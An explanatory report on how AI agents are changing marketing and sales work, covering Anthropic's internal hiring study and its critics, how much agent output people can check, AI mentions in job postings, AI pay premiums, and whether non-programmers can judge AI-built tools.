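Marketing and sales staff belong to the other half of the company, where the picture is different. In the non-technical departments, juniors made up about 26% of hires and 25% of staff, with no large change over the period, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*. Hiring in sales, finance and recruiting also grew faster than technical hiring. So even at Anthropic, heavy use of agents had not closed the junior route into these departments by mid-2026. (Whether it is closing elsewhere is a separate question.)

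Hiring managers changed what they look for. The researchers ran the scorecards for thousands of people hired since 2024 through another classifier. In technical interviews, autonomy and judgement came up more often, and technical domain expertise less often. One manager expected models to remain better in some fields than others, so wanted people who could move between fields. For non-technical jobs, 腾讯科技 reports a shift towards awareness of customers and commitment to the company's mission, and away from skill at carrying out tasks. The share of assessments that mentioned AI tools rose from about 7% to 28% for non-technical jobs, and from 5% to 15% for technical ones.

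These results make sense if agents do more of the execution. An employee who needs detailed directions adds to a manager's load, just as an agent does. But scorecards record what interviewers wrote about, and interviewers may have started writing about judgement because everyone at the company was talking about it.

### Objections to the study

Anthropic is a very unusual company, which makes its experience hard to generalize from. It employs people who build the tools, it had a reason to keep hiring because it had more customers than it could serve, and one employee described constant pressure to use Claude for everything. Anthropic acknowledged that an earlier study of its engineers had a similar limitation, since they had early access to the newest tools and worked in a relatively stable field. A manufacturer's marketing team doesn't have the same tools or the same reason to keep hiring.

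The company's growth makes the sales result especially hard to interpret, because deals per representative can rise without AI when demand is high. The researchers tried to address this kind of problem most carefully for engineers. They compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who had not, tracking the same people over time and removing changes that affected everyone in a given month. If an adopter goes from 40 code changes a month to 100 while non-adopters go from 40 to 60, the method attributes 40 of the adopter's 60 extra changes to the agent.

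The study can't show why people adopted the agent when they did. An engineer may start using one because a big coding project has just begun, and a sales representative because enquiries have started pouring in. In either case, the resulting increase in output would look like a benefit of the agent. The researchers acknowledge that adoption was not random. They found that agent-written code was no more likely than human-written code to be deleted or reversed within 90 days, which is some reassurance that engineers weren't just producing more bad code. The count of closed deals gives no similar reassurance about sales, because it doesn't show whether the customers stay.

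Outside researchers also questioned the motives behind the study, which appeared while Anthropic was preparing to go public. According to Bot Mutiny, Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that the study was written from the perspective of a company seeking investors and that no outside auditors had assessed it. Anthropic published totals and charts but no raw data, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called hiring fewer beginners shortsighted and found it strange to describe human attention as a "bottleneck".

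Baker has a point about the word. It implies that people are the limit, but agents take up so much of employees' attention partly because they still need correcting, and more reliable agents would take up less. The framing also suits a company that sells agents, since it implies that customers could get much more out of them by reorganizing their staff.

The direction of the main findings is still fairly believable. Logs of agent hours and chats don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI, and people who ran many more agents can be expected to spend more of their chats managing them. Timing probably doesn't explain all of the engineers' higher output either. But the study is not a sound basis for estimating the size of these effects at other companies. For sales, it is decent evidence that representatives can find uses for agents, but weak evidence of how many extra deals result.

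### How many outputs can one person check?

Reading alone can take up a lot of the week. Wilmers and colleagues converted agents' output into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
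| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Twelve hours of reading a week at that speed covers 180,000 words, about two novels. Nobody needs to read all of an agent's output, because much of it is intermediate work. But checking takes longer than reading. A marketer can read "the Team plan includes single sign-on" in two seconds and then spend three minutes finding out whether it does.

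The number of outputs a person can check is:

outputs checked = hours set aside for checking × 60 ÷ minutes per output

If the sales manager has ten hours a week to check renewal emails and each check takes three minutes, the manager can check 200 of the 1,000 emails the agent writes each week. If the agent starts writing 2,000 a week, the manager can still check only 200. Making each check quicker would increase that number. If the agent puts the quoted price and the matching line of the price list at the top of each draft, a check might take 90 seconds, and the manager could check 400.

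Answering agents' questions also takes up people's attention. Suppose an agent works for ten minutes, then needs two minutes of a person's time before it can continue. One person can keep six such agents busy, with no time left for anything else, and a seventh would only make the agents wait longer. This helps explain why agents at Anthropic spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Hochstein asks whether it matters to the business how busy the agents are. In sales, it often matters only if a customer is waiting for an answer, since an idle agent costs almost nothing.

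Colleagues may also have to check AI output, as did an IT team that received seven-page instructions written by AI. Huxiu reports that such messages are called "Claude grenades" and can take seconds to send but more than ten minutes to understand. A department that counts only the sender's time will overestimate how much time it has saved.

### Checking everything, sampling, or using a second agent

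Since the manager can't read all 1,000 emails, somebody has to decide which ones to read. To compare the options, suppose that 30 of the 1,000 contain a serious mistake, such as a wrong price, and that a person who reads a faulty email notices the mistake 90% of the time. These figures are invented.

| Method | Human time | Mistakes caught | Mistakes sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 1,000 emails | 50 hours | 27 | 3 |
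| Read a random 100 | 5 hours | 3 | 27 |
| Read the 100 riskiest, which contain 18 of the mistakes | 5 hours | 16 | 14 |
| Second agent flags 80% of the mistakes, and a person reads the flagged emails | 3.6 hours | 22 | 8 |
| The same, but the second agent flags only 40% of the mistakes | 3 hours | 11 | 19 |

The last two rows assume that the second agent also flags 5% of the good emails by mistake, so the person reads about 50 emails that were fine.

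Reading everything catches the most errors but takes more than a full week of one person's time. The 90% figure is probably optimistic, because people get bored after several hundred emails that are nearly all correct. Reading everything makes sense for the first week or two of a new agent, or for a few high-stakes documents such as contracts.

A random sample is meant to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, and it catches very few of them before they go out. With these numbers, the manager would find at least one mistake in about 94% of weeks, and could then correct the instruction that caused it. If one outdated price caused all 30 mistakes, fixing the price list would prevent another 30 the next week. Checking the riskiest emails instead, such as those that mention a discount, catches more mistakes for the same effort, but the manager learns little about the rest.

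Anthropic's employees already use agents to review other agents' work, and one employee has an assistant agent that sorts through requests from the other agents. A second agent that is good at reviewing looks like the best choice in the table, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. If both read the same outdated price list, the second will approve every wrong price, and adding a third agent that reads the same list would not help. Giving the reviewer a different source, or using ordinary software to compare prices with the billing system, should work better than asking the same model to look again.

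A sensible manager would probably combine these methods by running automatic checks on every email and having a person read the flagged ones, the risky ones, and a small random sample of the rest. The sample shows whether the second agent is missing errors. The team can also test this setup by planting ten wrong prices among the drafts and counting how many get through, as long as someone removes those before they reach a customer.

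All of this work depends on people who can recognize a bad email. Neely describes a company that decided it didn't need junior analysts because executives could query its data with AI. But writing and defending such queries is how juniors learn what to question. According to Huxiu, some law firms have partly solved this problem by having junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together. A sales team could do the same with a new representative and an experienced account executive. This would take more of the team's scarce attention at first, but it would give the team a second person who can check the agents' work.

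### What sales leaders say has changed

The five sales executives in Kulp's article say they spend more time choosing tools, building them and planning. Navid Zolfaghari, chief sales officer at the automation company Zapier, says chief revenue officers now "need to be builders". He redesigned processes including meeting preparation. Before a meeting, salespeople now receive a document that combines information about the customer from the CRM, Zapier's strategy documents and public earnings reports.

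Zapier also discourages private messages and asks staff to use shared channels, so that its AI system can draw on what they write. Anthropic's study describes a similar pressure, with private work becoming "invisible, confusing, and discouraged". Shared channels help agents find information, but employees may be less willing to admit there that a deal is going badly, which a sales manager needs to know.

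Jason Forget, CRO at Resolve AI, is building a system called Deal Pulse. It compares a salesperson's forecast with evidence from calls and messages, and flags deals that are supposedly about to close but are missing something. Sales managers could then spend less time inspecting deals and more time helping to close them. Forget also worries that quality and consistency suffer when employees make too many agents of their own, and sees making sure salespeople have the best shared tools as a growing part of the CRO's job.

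Much of the new work is fairly mundane, such as vetting tools and connecting them. Jeff Santelices, CRO at Responsive, was skeptical about AI in sales about a year and a half before the article. The company's salespeople can now produce account plans for their whole territory in days, but Santelices and the revenue operations team had to vet more than 50 tools, and Responsive uses several outside firms to connect its AI platforms. Overman reports spending more time on strategy than ever, but is waiting for better connections between programs. Identity Digital doesn't expect to have its AI tools fully integrated until early 2027.

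None of these executives gave Kulp a breakdown of their hours, and some work for companies that sell automation, which gives them a reason to sound enthusiastic. They also run their departments, so strategy was always part of their job. A junior salesperson who saves five hours may spend them on more calls or on checking drafts. Faisal reports that some companies in Anthropic's interview study moved staff towards tasks that models can't do, including sales judgement, which is a little evidence of a similar shift at lower levels. Many departments are at an earlier stage. In a survey of 100 CROs by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart, cited by Kulp, 37 rated their AI capabilities as below average, and many CROs reported trouble with integrating tools, poor data infrastructure and the lack of a clear playbook.

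## How have marketing and sales job descriptions changed?

About 15% of US marketing job postings mentioned AI at the end of 2025, up from about 8% at the start of the year. The share for all US job postings was 4.2%. The data on sales jobs alone is much poorer, but in a July 2026 count of ads for sales, marketing and customer success jobs combined, 17% mentioned AI skills. Employers mostly write about AI in general terms and seldom name a tool. Few seem to ask for someone who can build or supervise agents.

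### How many postings mention AI

The 15% figure for marketing postings that mention AI comes from Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed. It counts a posting as mentioning AI if the text contains any of a set of keywords, such as "machine learning", "generative AI" or "Chat GPT". The share for all US jobs had reached 5.4% by April 2026, according to its *US Labor Market Snapshot* (2026). If marketing's share grew at the same rate, about 19% of marketing postings would have mentioned AI by then.

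The share of ads that mention AI can also rise because other ads disappear. At the end of 2025, US postings that mentioned AI were 134% above their February 2020 level, but total postings were only 6% above theirs, and hiring in marketing was especially weak. In Australia, ads mentioning AI skills on the job site SEEK rose 72.6% in the year to October 2026, while all ads fell 6.4%, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*.

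Published shares for marketing differ widely:

| Source | Share | Date | What counts | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcast (2025) | 8% | July 2025 report, probably 2024 data | A required AI skill | Marketing and PR postings |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | 8.4%, then 14.9% | Start and end of 2025 | Any AI keyword | US marketing postings on Indeed |
| CXL (2026) | 30%, then 37% | January and May 2026 | Any mention of AI | About 1,000, then 750 job descriptions |

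The 8% and 8.4% figures are from nearly the same time and agree well, which is slightly surprising because Lightcast, a company that collects online job ads and sells analysis of them, usually gets lower numbers than Indeed. For all US jobs in 2025, Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) gives 2.5%, and PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) gives 2.8% using Lightcast's data. Lightcast looks for skills on its own list, which is stricter than looking for any mention. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) notes that Lightcast updates this list each year, so a little of the growth may come from new entries.

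CXL's 30% is harder to reconcile with Indeed's 14.9%, because the two are only weeks apart and both count mentions. The sample is the most likely explanation. CXL, which sells marketing courses, scraped its job descriptions from the web and doesn't explain how it chose them. Another CXL article, *We analyzed 1,000 marketing job listings*, gives 42.9%. A random sample of 1,000 would normally vary by chance by about three percentage points either way, so CXL's two samples, or the keywords, must have been quite different. Indeed's figure is the better guide to how common the mentions are, while CXL's data are more useful for seeing how employers word their requirements.

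Rework's *AI Skill Requirements Are Now Showing Up in Marketing, Finance, and Legal* (2026) gives higher figures of 34% for marketing managers and 47% for sales operations, and credits Lightcast without linking to a report. It reports that the figure for marketing managers rose from 8% to 34% in eighteen months. At the 50% annual growth that Lightcast itself reported for marketing, 8% would have become about 15%. Neither of Rework's figures is usable without a traceable original source.

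LinkedIn's growth rates are little help in estimating what share of job postings require AI literacy. *Marketing jobs are among the most exposed to AI* (Fore, 2026) reports that LinkedIn postings requiring AI literacy rose 113% in a year, while *LinkedIn members with AI literacy skills 78% more likely to be hired* (Rijo, 2026) puts the rise at about 65%. A 113% rise could take the share from 1% to about 2%, or from 20% to about 43%.

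*AI skills appear in 17% of GTM job ads, index finds* (Tarre, 2026) gives the closest usable figure for sales. The 17% comes from the consultancy Pointer Strategy and covers 8,209 go-to-market (GTM) ads over 90 days. It is an average across several kinds of job, so the figure for sales alone could be much higher or lower. The CRO Report's *Will AI Replace SDRs?* finds AI or machine learning in 31.7% of 1,298 ads for sales executives. That figure is a poor guide to what employers want from a sales development representative (SDR), because the jobs are senior and some of the ads may mention AI only because the company sells it.

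### Naming a tool, knowing AI or running agents

A keyword count of job ads doesn't distinguish between different kinds of AI requirement. Of three companies hiring an email marketer, one might ask for experience with ChatGPT and another for somebody "comfortable with AI", while the third might want a person to build an agent that drafts the weekly newsletter and to check what it writes.

Job postings that mention AI usually do so in general terms. Indeed Hiring Lab examined the text around AI keywords in several hundred thousand postings from July 2024 to June 2025. Nearly 74% of the postings used the term "AI", and only 2% mentioned ChatGPT. About 52% concerned building or using AI, and another 14% mentioned it because the employer uses AI in recruitment. Roughly a quarter gave no clear context, with phrases such as "we are an AI-first company". Cory Stahle, an economist at Indeed, says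 in Axios' *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026) that many employers "don't necessarily know what they want to do with AI."

Marketing job ads were more specific than most, with over 60% of those that mentioned AI concerning its development or use. If that share still held at the end of 2025, about 9% of all marketing postings asked for work with AI, compared with the 15% that mentioned it.

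Employers are naming specific AI tools more often, but from a very low base. In CXL's samples, mentions of ChatGPT or GPT rose from 3.4% of marketing descriptions in January 2026 to 5.5% in May, and mentions of Claude rose from 1.1% (about 11 ads) to 4.6% (about 35). Roughly 19 in 20 employers in the May sample didn't name ChatGPT, although CXL calls specific tools "table stakes". Mentions of "AI tools" or "AI tooling" rose further, from 5% to 15%. Employers have good reason to prefer the general phrase, since the best tool may change soon after they hire someone.

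Requests for skills with AI agents are also growing fast, but they are still rarer than requests for AI skills in general. Lightcast found that they rose from 0.06% of US postings in 2024 to 0.23% in 2025, or nearly 90,000 postings. Using Lightcast data from August 2025, edX lists 3,028 monthly postings for "AI agents" and 120,682 for "artificial intelligence". In Australia, mentions of agentic AI nearly tripled in the year to September 2026, according to Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)*, although most AI mentions there are in information technology.

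None of these figures is specific to marketing or sales. Go-to-market engineers are an exception to the low numbers, since building AI workflows is much of their job. For other staff, the count may miss some supervision of AI, because an employer can ask for somebody to "review AI-generated copy for accuracy", which is part of managing agents, without mentioning agents.

PwC divides AI jobs into developer jobs, which need advanced AI skills, and user jobs, which need only AI literacy or applied skills. User jobs accounted for about nine-tenths of the growth in US AI postings in 2025.

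A job title that mentions AI doesn't always mean the job requires AI skills. In early 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab found 822 US job titles that mentioned AI and had at least five ads each, up from 159 in 2023, and 63% of them were outside tech. Some employers in the Netherlands want marketing specialists who use AI, while some in France want salespeople to sell AI products. One American ad, for a "Real Estate Agent – AI Lead System Included", seems to offer AI as a perk rather than require skill with it.

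### Different jobs, or different tasks in the same job?

Employers can also respond to AI without mentioning it, by advertising less of the work that AI can do. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) looked for this in about 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. They sampled these from Lightcast's more than 188 million postings for the period, drawing a random 5% from each combination of occupation, industry and seniority.

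One language model extracted three to ten tasks from each posting, and another scored them. A task scores 1 if an ordinary AI tool could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. It scores 0.5 if that would need extra software around the tool, and 0 otherwise. The posting's exposure is the average of these scores, with double weight for tasks that match specialized skills. Unlike Massenkoff and McCrory's exposure measure, this one doesn't account for whether people actually use AI for a task.

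A posting for a shop assistant scored below 0.1, because only one of its seven tasks, monitoring stock, had any exposure. Search marketing strategists averaged 0.73, which put them among the ten most exposed occupations.

Average exposure across all postings depends on which jobs employers advertise and on what those jobs contain:

E = Σ w<sub>c</sub> × E<sub>c</sub>

Here c is a type of job (an occupation at a given level in a given industry), w<sub>c</sub> is its share of postings and E<sub>c</sub> is its average exposure. With 0 for the 2021 value and Δ for the change since then, the change in the average is:

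ΔE = Σ Δw<sub>c</sub> × E<sub>c,0</sub> + Σ w<sub>c,0</sub> × ΔE<sub>c</sub> + Σ Δw<sub>c</sub> × ΔE<sub>c</sub>

The three sums are hiring reallocation, job redesign and the interaction between them. Suppose the economy has only two jobs:

| | Copywriter | Field salesperson |
|---|---|---|
| Share of postings, 2021 | 50% | 50% |
| Share of postings, later | 40% | 60% |
| Exposure, 2021 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
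| Exposure, later | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Employers now advertise fewer copywriting jobs, and the copywriters they still want must interview customers as well as write. Average exposure falls from 0.55 to 0.46, a change of −0.09, which breaks down as follows:

- Reallocation: (−0.1 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.3) = −0.05
- Redesign: (0.5 × −0.1) + (0.5 × 0) = −0.05
- Interaction: (−0.1 × −0.1) + (0.1 × 0) = +0.01

The interaction is positive because the redesign affects copywriters, and there are now fewer copywriting jobs for it to affect.

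Wang and colleagues compare the sizes of the three parts and ignore their signs. In the example, reallocation would get 0.05 ÷ 0.11, or 45%, redesign another 45% and the interaction 9%. For the real data, they added up the sizes over every quarter from the third quarter of 2023:

| Postings | Reallocation | Redesign | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.0% | 39.5% | 8.5% |
| Junior | 60.2% | 18.2% | 21.6% |
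| Intermediate | 47.7% | 45.0% | 7.3% |
| Senior | 70.8% | 24.0% | 5.2% |

Saying that reallocation caused 52% of the fall in exposure is therefore only loosely accurate, because the percentages compare the sizes of movements that sometimes offset each other. But both reallocation and redesign pushed exposure down after mid-2023, so counting vacancies by job title would miss much of the change.

For senior jobs, most of the adjustment came from reallocation, meaning that employers advertised a different mix of jobs. Reallocation was also the largest part for junior jobs, but the interaction was unusually large. It came mostly from employers advertising more of a type of junior job while its exposure fell, or fewer while its exposure rose. "Intermediate" is a rather loose label because it covers every posting without clear words about seniority, about 87% of the sample.

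Average exposure fell by less than 4%, from 0.404 before ChatGPT's release to 0.389 after it. The decline was uneven. Exposure was about 0.018 below its 2021 level in late 2023, 0.006 below in the third quarter of 2024 and 0.020 below in the second quarter of 2025.

AI may not be the main cause. Among senior jobs, reallocation away from exposed work began in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Interest rates were rising that year, and finance, information and professional services are sensitive to rates and have many exposed jobs. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis within each sector. Redesign looked much the same, and reallocation was smaller but still there. This check can't rule out that companies in the same sector cut copywriters before field salespeople whenever money is tight.

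The redesign result is more interesting for marketers because it concerns jobs that employers still want to fill, but it could partly reflect a change in which firms are hiring. If small firms stop advertising for marketing specialists and large firms continue, the average job description changes even if no employer has rewritten one. The study also has no separate decomposition for marketing or sales, so it doesn't show how much of either department's work employers have redesigned.

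### Which skills gain and lose mentions

Broadly, job postings are mentioning AI terms more and routine work less. Popa, Oprea and Bâra (2026) studied 157,552 postings from 2018 to 2025 in *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce*, and found more mentions of "prompt engineering" and "model validation" and fewer of "data entry" and "manual coding". They combined a dozen public datasets, several of which contain only AI or data jobs, so part of the rise in AI terms may come from which datasets cover which years.

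Among marketing jobs, CXL found that mentions of AI increased most in performance and growth roles, where people buy advertising and study the response. The share of these descriptions that mentioned AI rose from 32% in January 2026 to 63% in May. In May it was 28% for content and search roles and 24% for brand and creative ones. The jump is probably too large to be chance, but CXL doesn't give the number of performance jobs. If there were 75 in the May sample, the 63% would have a margin of error of about 11 points. Mentions of "automation" also rose, from 13% to 21% of all the marketing descriptions, though marketers have long used that word for scheduled emails.

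The share of job descriptions that mention AI rose from about 32% to 50% at director level and from about 30% to 40% at mid-senior level, but hardly changed at entry level. CXL thinks employers assume that beginners already know AI. The lack of change could just as well mean that employers don't care whether beginners know AI, or that they prefer to teach it themselves.

Employers who want AI skills also want many ordinary skills. *Tech for Non-Tech Workers* (Tuohy-Farmer, Lowney and Hatton, 2026) found that eight of the ten most common skills in AI job postings were unrelated to AI, including communication, management and problem solving. Similarly, Rady School of Management's *LinkedIn Skills on the Rise 2026* shows AI literacy fourth on LinkedIn's list of rising sales skills, behind managing the CRM, improving processes and expanding accounts. Relationship development is fifth and negotiation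 tenth.

PwC reports that the most AI-exposed jobs are adding tasks that need empathy, judgement and creativity 2.5 times as fast as the least exposed jobs. It also reports that exposed junior roles are seven times as likely as the least exposed junior roles to require skills such as leadership and strategic thinking. Some of that second difference probably existed long before ChatGPT, because exposed junior jobs include a lot of office work, such as trainee analyst roles, while the least exposed are mostly manual, such as kitchen assistant roles.

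Employers still ask for AI skills much more often in technical jobs than in marketing jobs. At the end of 2025, 45% of US data and analytics postings on Indeed mentioned AI, three times the share in marketing. *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?* (Hilman and Koltai, 2026) examined AI-related job ads in ten countries. Science, engineering and other technical jobs accounted for 75% to 85% of these ads, and management and business jobs for another 10% to 20%.

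That seems to contradict Tuohy-Farmer and colleagues, who put more than 56% of AI jobs outside tech. Some of the difference arises because Hilman and Koltai searched for terms such as "data science" and "business intelligence" as well as AI, which was bound to bring in many technical jobs. Their technical group may also be broader than Lightcast's, which covers only IT and computer science. Lightcast does find that an individual job is more likely to be an AI job in IT (20%) than in marketing and PR (8%).

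### Does learning AI raise a marketer's pay?

Lightcast's 2025 report found that job postings listing AI skills offered salaries 28% higher, or nearly $18,000 a year more, than postings without them. This figure compares different jobs, not the same person's pay before and after learning AI, so it doesn't support the advice in Quartz's *AI skills now add $18,000 to your salary, new study says* that anybody who wants a raise should learn AI.

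Suppose a retailer advertises 20 marketing analyst jobs at $100,000 and 80 sales assistant jobs at $40,000. Ten of the analyst ads and four of the assistant ads mention AI, but pay for each job is the same whether or not the ad mentions it. Average pay is $82,900 in the 14 ads that mention AI and $47,000 in the other 86. The apparent AI premium is 76%, but an analyst or assistant who learned AI and stayed in the same job would earn nothing extra.

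PwC's 2025 US wage premiums for AI skills seem to have the same problem. They range from 24% in government to 150% in consumer markets, with 55% in professional services and 65% in technology, media and telecoms. PwC attributes the 150% to specialized roles in which AI skills are scarce. But a retailer's AI jobs are probably at head office, while many of its other jobs are in shops, so the mix of jobs could easily produce much of that gap. The American Marketing Association's *The 2026 AMA State of Marketing Careers Report* (OBrien and Heisler, 2026) cites another PwC figure, a 56% premium, in its career advice. That figure covers AI-skilled workers in general, so it isn't a reliable guide to the raise a marketer could expect.

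A fairer comparison would use ads with the same title, city and level of experience. Hilman and Koltai cite earlier studies that found a pay premium for AI skills even within firms and comparable job titles, so the mix of occupations probably doesn't explain all of it. But those studies date from 2019 and 2021, when AI skills in job ads mostly meant machine learning, and using Claude to draft a campaign is much easier to learn. Employers with stronger AI requirements also tended to pay more overall, so a marketer who moves to one of them may get a raise because of the employer rather than the skill.

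People who acquire AI skills may also differ from those who don't. Rijo reports that LinkedIn members who list AI literacy are 78% more likely to be hired, but only 1.2% of members list any AI skill. That small group may well be more ambitious, or better at writing profiles, than other members.

Studies that follow workers are more informative, though few are about marketing. Wang and colleagues cite research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked a survey of chatbot use in Denmark to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. The study covered an early period of adoption, and later tools are far more capable. For copywriters, the effect on pay could be negative. Tuohy-Farmer and colleagues describe a Financial Times analysis of Lightcast data in which pay for AI-related jobs was often higher in technical fields but trended down in some writing roles.

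A proper test would offer AI training to a random half of 2,000 marketers and compare the two groups' pay two years later. If the half offered training earned $1,500 more on average, that would be a sound estimate of the offer's effect on pay. The gain would probably shrink once most marketers had taken similar courses. Learning AI could still be worthwhile without a raise if it helps someone keep their job or finish work by five o'clock.

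### What job ads can't show

Job ads describe vacancies, but most of the people whose work is changing already have a job. In a survey by Indeed, about 43% of US workers said they regularly used AI at work in 2025, ten times the share of postings that mentioned it. Ricky Pearl, co-founder of Pointer Strategy, told Tarre that companies expect existing staff to learn AI on the job instead of hiring for it. Stripe's coaching program also trains existing staff. If it succeeds, hundreds of marketers could be running agents without Stripe having readvertised their jobs.

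The wording of a job ad is also weak evidence of what the employer needs. A manager who has to replace somebody quickly may copy the last ad, including tasks that an agent now does. Other managers let AI write the ad. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (Chen, Sun and Yuan, 2026) cites a study by Wiles and Horton in which employers who received AI-written drafts posted more jobs but described them less informatively.

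More encouragingly, Chen and colleagues found that in 14 million vacancies at Chinese listed firms from 2018 to 2022, firms with more AI patents named more skills and used fewer vague phrases such as "familiar with". These firms develop AI themselves, so the finding may not apply to a sales manager who asks a chatbot to write a job ad. But both studies suggest that AI can change how employers describe a job even if the job stays the same. Some of the redesign that Wang and colleagues measured could therefore be a change in wording.

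Employers also leave out skills they take for granted. Few ask marketers to know how to use email, and mentions of AI could eventually fall in the same way once everybody uses it. Some jobs are never advertised online, for example when a sales director promotes a colleague who has been building agents.

Surveys of workers avoid some of these problems. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, ask a representative sample of American adults whether they use generative AI for their job, and publish a separate quarterly figure for people in sales. Someone who runs ten agents and someone who once asked ChatGPT to shorten an email could both answer yes.

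## Do marketers and salespeople need to be able to program?

Most marketers and salespeople don't need to write code, because agents can now write it for them. But they need to be able to describe exactly what a tool should do and recognize when its results are wrong. A tool that holds customer data, or that colleagues depend on every day, usually needs someone with engineering skills to check and maintain it.

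### What engineers do besides writing code

A marketer at a company that sells booking software to gyms might want a tool that scores leads by how likely each gym is to buy, because the salespeople can't call every lead. Building this tool takes at least six engineering skills, and writing the code is only one of them.

The marketer first has to specify the process exactly, including whether a gym that signed up and cancelled within a month counts as a buyer, and what score a gym gets if nobody has recorded how many members it has. A colleague would ask about these cases or make a sensible guess, but an agent may decide them while writing the code and never mention it.

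The tool also has to connect to the CRM to read leads and write scores back without overwriting anything. Testing has to check that the scores are right, not only that the program runs. Security covers who can see the leads and what the tool's login allows it to change. Maintenance covers later problems, such as an administrator renaming a CRM field or the tool's author leaving.

Marketers and salespeople already do some of this. Anyone who has written a rule for routing leads has specified a process, and marketing operations specialists connect systems for a living. Few have had to think much about security or maintenance, because their software vendors handled most of it.

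### Three views of who will need these skills

The most expansive view is that every knowledge worker will build software. Stripe's coaching program has roughly this aim, and many people are already building applications. Lovable, a platform that turns written descriptions into working applications, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026, according to Deng, Fan and Meng's *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026).

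A more modest view is that domain expertise is enough, because agents write the code. A sales manager who knows the customers and prices would describe the tool they need and judge the results, as they might with a hired programmer.

Others think specialists will still be needed for anything that has to be reliable. An agent may well build a lead-scoring tool in an afternoon, but someone has to keep it running for the next two years and check whether unauthorized people can open it.

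These views are partly compatible. An employee could build useful tools for personal use and still need an engineer for one that the whole sales team relies on. The views differ mainly on how far anyone can trust a tool just because it worked on the first day.

### Does domain expertise matter more than a coding job?

The best evidence for relying on domain expertise is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with the coding agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the important decisions and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

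The researchers counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the person achieved what they set out to do and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes that matched the task, or the person's explicit confirmation. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Nearly 90% of these sessions in both groups succeeded at least partly, but many left no hard evidence, so they didn't count as verified.

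Knowing the task mattered more than having a software job. A model rated each person's expertise in the task from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce.

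Across all sessions, novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or above. The gap between software and other occupations was only about four percentage points. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a marketer may need only a decent grasp of the task to get most of the benefit.

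The expertise comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the person had a software job. But it has a serious weakness, because the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript. If Claude misunderstands a request and the session goes badly, the person may look confused and the model may rate them as a novice. People who know a task well are also more likely to ask for tests, and passing tests count as evidence of success. Novices achieved at least partial success 77% of the time, compared with 91% to 92% for people rated intermediate or above, a much smaller relative difference than on the stricter measure of success.

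The comparison of occupations could be wrong in either direction. Software engineers routinely save their changes in a version control system, which gives the model evidence of success that a salesperson's session may lack. But the model may also overcount salespeople's successes, for example when a salesperson writes "perfect, thanks" about a tool with a hidden flaw.

The marketers and salespeople in the data also chose to use a programming tool and decided what to build with it. If five of a company's 100 salespeople use Claude Code, they are probably the ones who like this kind of work, so their success rate is weak evidence of how the other 95 would do if their manager required them to use it.

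Anthropic could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards, so a lead-scoring tool that passed its tests would count as a verified success even if it then sent salespeople to the wrong prospects for a year.

### Can marketers tell when an analysis is wrong?

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested this with ten marketing, sales and business development professionals who had no professional experience in programming or data science. Participants read plain-English accounts of how an AI had analyzed 27 weeks of a fictional TV company's sales data. With every task, the researchers warned them that the AI often makes mistakes and asked them to list its shortcomings. The researchers also offered the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

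The ten participants found many real flaws, but none consistently, and each missed some serious ones. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but only tried $1,000, and five participants noticed this. Most didn't notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored the time of year, which marketers think about constantly.

Layout made some difference. In a second survey of 18 people, eight of the nine who saw the pricing analysis as separate steps spotted the flaw, compared with four of the nine who saw the same steps with alternative methods listed beside them.

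The samples are very small, and the AI was a 2024 model that made more mistakes than current ones would. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they don't make people better at noticing those that remain. The participants might have done better with their own company's data, though, because they had no sense of what an invented company's sales should look like.

These results conflict less with Anthropic's than they seem to. The participants knew marketing, but Anthropic's model would probably have rated several of them as novices at the analysis, because they didn't know what to check. The marketer who wants to score gyms may be in the same position, knowing very well which gyms buy but having little idea how to judge a prediction.

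### What happened with spreadsheets

Office workers have built software without programmers for decades by making spreadsheets. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines inspections of 85 working spreadsheets and reports that 94% contained errors. Most of these inspections were commercial audits, which companies probably commission for their larger and more important spreadsheets. The error rate also depends on how carefully the inspectors look. The seven sets of audits covered in *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) found errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets overall, but the most recent audits, which were generally more careful, found errors in at least 86% of the spreadsheets they examined.

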